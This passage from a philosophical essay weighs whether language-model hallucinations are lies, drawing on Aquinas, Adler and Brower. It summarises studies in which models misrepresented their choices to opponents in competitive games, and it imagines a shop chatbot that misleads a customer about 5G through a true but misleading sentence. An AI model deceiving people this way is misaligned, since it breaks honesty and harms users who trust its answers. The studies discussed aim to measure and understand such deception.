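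The first developer may still be at fault. If he knows that his training method makes wrong answers more persuasive and does nothing about it, he foresees that users will be deceived. The deception is outside his intention, like the attacker's death in Aquinas's example of self-defence, but he has not taken due care.

Training a language model favours outputs that convince raters, much as natural selection favours an anglerfish whose lure attracts prey. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) use the anglerfish and birds that feign injury as examples of deceptive behaviour that need not be intentional. The fish can move its lure without any idea of what its prey will think. Selection explains how the fish came to behave this way, but an intention would have to be something in the fish that directs the behaviour towards deceiving its prey.

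A functionalist could look for something similar in a model. If the model aims to cause a false belief, it should produce fewer falsehoods when they can no longer influence anyone, and Taylor and Bergen tested this prediction.

### Deception defined without intention

Taylor and Bergen define deception without mentioning intention, because researchers still disagree about whether models have intentions. They call an output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or the prompt, and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. They distinguish deception from hallucination.

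The researchers had 18 models play simple games for points. Each model chose option A or B and wrote a message to the other player in its own words, and then the other player chose. In the competitive game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so the model could profit by misleading the other player about its choice. The researchers never prompted it to do so. They ran each condition 144 times and counted how often a model's message contradicted its choice.

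They then changed the game to see whether the models misrepresented their choices less often when there was less to gain from it.

| Comparison with the standard competitive game | Models that misrepresented their choice significantly less often |
|---|---|
| All rewards are zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

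After correction for multiple comparisons, the overall effect of changing the rewards remained statistically significant in only four models. The third row is the most relevant to effective falsity, because a false message can't change anything once the other player has chosen. In that case, 11 models sent fewer false messages. Models that scored higher on a separate reasoning test tended to adjust their behaviour more in response to some of these changes.

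Taylor and Bergen don't conclude that the models had intentions. A functionalist could argue that they did, because a falsehood that becomes rarer when it can't influence anyone seems to be aimed at influencing someone. A Thomist would reply that the anglerfish also adjusts its lure to circumstances. The evidence concerns messages that contradicted a choice the model had just made, so it doesn't show that a hallucinated birthplace is aimed at influencing what a reader believes.

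### Deception defined with intention

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, keep intention in their definition of deception. They define it as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. They tested for it with ordinary questions that gave models no reason to deceive.

Each question lists facts about who can contact whom. If Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carl, then Ann can contact Carl. The facts appear in random order, and the model must answer yes or no to whether the first person can contact the last. Some chains are complete and others have one link missing. Wu and colleagues calculate two scores, the first of which is meant to detect a hidden goal:

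intention score = log (share correct on complete chains / share correct on broken chains)

If a model is right about 90 per cent of complete chains and 45 per cent of broken ones, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69. A positive score means the model tends to claim connections that don't exist, and a negative score means it tends to deny connections that do. The researchers also reverse the wording of the questions and average the results, so that a preference for the word "yes" cancels out.

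The second score, the behaviour score, is meant to detect answers that conflict with the model's belief. After a question about a long broken chain, the researchers ask about a short stretch that contains the same missing link. The score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The researchers assume that an easy question is more likely to reveal what the model believes.

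Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions of each type and length. Both scores generally rose as the chains grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B began to contradict themselves at 20 people, and the smaller model phi-4 at five. Models that scored high on one measure also tended to score high on the other, with a rank correlation above 0.69.

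The researchers accept that neither score is enough by itself. A model with a consistent false belief could have a high intention score, and a model that guesses at hard questions could have a high behaviour score. They regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception, but an honest mistake could also produce both. Suppose a woman has to answer yes or no after reading 40 shuffled facts. She loses track, assumes the chain is complete and says yes. A minute later, she correctly answers the short question. She has contradicted herself, and she would tend to err in the same direction every time, but she hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

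Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the prompt included a user's hunch that a connection existed, the two models tested became more inclined to claim one, but the models' behaviour scores hardly changed. Wu and colleagues conclude that self-contradiction depends mainly on the length of the chain. Their definition requires a deliberate attempt to create a false belief, which their scores don't establish.

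### What the two definitions imply for Cases A to C

| Case | Without intention (Taylor and Bergen) | With intention (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Chicago" for Obama | Not deception, because a wrong city doesn't help to answer the question | Not deception if the model gives the same wrong answer consistently |
| B: "Portland" for an unknown person | Not deception, because no truth about her was available | Not deception, because the model is guessing |
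| C: an invented legal case | Possibly deception, depending on the instructions and the information available | Deception only if the model considers the case invented and deliberately presents it as real |

Suppose a lawyer tells a model to write a brief that will persuade a judge. An invented precedent serves that instruction if the judge trusts it, so it meets the second of Taylor and Bergen's conditions. It meets the first only if the model had information showing that the case didn't exist. A model that generates a plausible case name may have had no such information.

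The definition that Taylor and Bergen adapted from research on animals doesn't include this condition. It requires only that the recipient take a signal to mean something untrue and act on it, and that the sender benefit. If approval counts as a benefit, then an invented case that pleases the lawyer is deceptive even if nothing in the model contradicts it. *AI Deception* (2023) similarly argues that people can identify deceptive behaviour in AI systems that don't strictly have beliefs or goals.

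Such definitions help predict harm, because readers need protection from convincing falsehoods whether or not anyone intended them. But deception in this sense isn't effective falsity. Aquinas could agree that a hallucination deceives the way an anglerfish's lure does and still hold that its falsity is only material.

Some AI researchers drop the intention to deceive from their definition of lying but still require that the statement conflict with the speaker's belief. When Cooney and colleagues used a language model to judge whether other models had lied, they told it that a lie is a statement the assistant believes to be false. Under this definition, a true statement could be a lie if the assistant believed it was false, but a sincere factual error could not. This is close to Aquinas's formal falsity.

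### Abraham and misleading truths

An output can also deceive people when every word is true. The classic example is Abraham, who feared that men in a foreign land would kill him to take his wife Sarah, and told them she was his sister. This was true, because she was his father's daughter by another mother. Aquinas agrees with Augustine that Abraham wished to hide the truth without telling a lie.

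The philosopher Jonathan Adler uses the story to argue that deceiving people by what one says isn't always lying. He considers it obvious that Abraham deceived the king, yet Augustine says Abraham only concealed something of the truth. Brower disagrees, because he counts indirect assertions as assertions. If Abraham called Sarah his sister so that the king would conclude she wasn't his wife, then he indirectly asserted that she wasn't, and so he lied.

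Brower can still accept Aquinas's verdict by supposing that Abraham intended only to conceal the marriage. A person can conceal something without wanting anyone to believe the opposite, as when he declines to say how he voted. But Abraham's plan seems to have required people to believe that Sarah was free to marry, because he would still have been in danger if the king had merely been unsure.

If Abraham did intend this false belief, Aquinas's verdict is easier to defend on Adler's view. "She is my sister" was true and Abraham believed it, so the sentence has neither material nor formal falsity. Brower could appeal to Aquinas's remark that a figurative statement states what its hearers should understand by it, since the king could reasonably take Abraham to mean that Sarah was unmarried. But Aquinas makes that remark to explain why figures of speech are not lies, and doesn't apply it to Abraham.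 Adler's distinction between lying and misleading therefore fits the text better, although Brower is right that people can assert some things indirectly.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a phone has 5G. The product table lists only 4G, and the model outputs "This phone connects to fast mobile networks across the country." The sentence is true, but the customer concludes that the phone has 5G and buys it. If a human salesman had written the sentence to make her believe this, Brower would say that he lied, and Adler would say that he misled her without lying. Both would agree that he intended to deceive her.

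If the model produced the sentence only because advertisements often contain such phrases, the customer is deceived but nobody intended it. If it produces the phrase for customers who want 5G and gives the others a plain answer, a functionalist has some evidence of an aim to mislead. Taylor and Bergen's definition could count this output as deceptive, since it communicates the opposite of what the table shows and helps to make a sale. A check for factual errors would find none in the sentence.

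### Whether ordinary people think machines lie

Linda Coleman and Paul Kay ran an experiment in 1981 that closely matches Aquinas's analysis. They described eight situations, one for each combination of whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether he intended to deceive. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, reports that the speaker's belief was the strongest predictor of whether people called something a lie, and actual falsity the weakest. When a speaker who intended to deceive said something true that he believed was false, 70 per cent said he was lying.

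Kneer asked whether people judge machines in the same way. He told 333 participants about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true.

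| Ken's statement | Participants who said that the human lied | Participants who said that the robot lied |
|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 92% |
| True by accident | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row wasn't statistically significant. In each version, about three-quarters or more of the participants said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though fewer said so of the robot than of the human when the statement was true. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. When Ken's statement was true, fewer than 20 per cent thought that he had deceived the guest, so most participants distinguished lying from successful deception, as Aquinas does. When the statement was false, about 10 percentage points more people said that Ken had lied than said that he intended to deceive, which suggests that some didn't think lying requires an intention to deceive.

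These results don't show that people regard hallucinations as lies, because in the story the robot's statement contradicts what it thinks. A closer test would describe a chatbot that gives a wrong birthday without having learned the right one.

Later research deals with real chatbots but is less direct. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues searched three million reviews of AI apps for complaints about hallucinations, using search phrases that included "bot is lying". They didn't measure how many reviewers used that phrase or meant it literally. In *Banal deception and human-AI ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied people's perceptions of ChatGPT, but they count any false or misleading output as "banal" deception, whether or not anyone intended it. They found that people became more cautious after encountering such output, and that education affected whom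 people held responsible.

People's judgements also depend on how a company describes its product, as the title of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) indicates. A company that presents a chatbot as a friend may encourage users to mistake its errors for lies. Studies comparing the norms people apply to assertions by chatbots and by humans are still in progress, according to *NIHAI*, HERA's summary of a project that Kneer leads.

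Kneer warns that if people blame machines for lying, they may put too little blame on the humans who use them. The developer who trains a model to sell phones by misleading customers would benefit from this mistake. His customers might complain that the chatbot lied to them, although he was the one who intended to deceive them.
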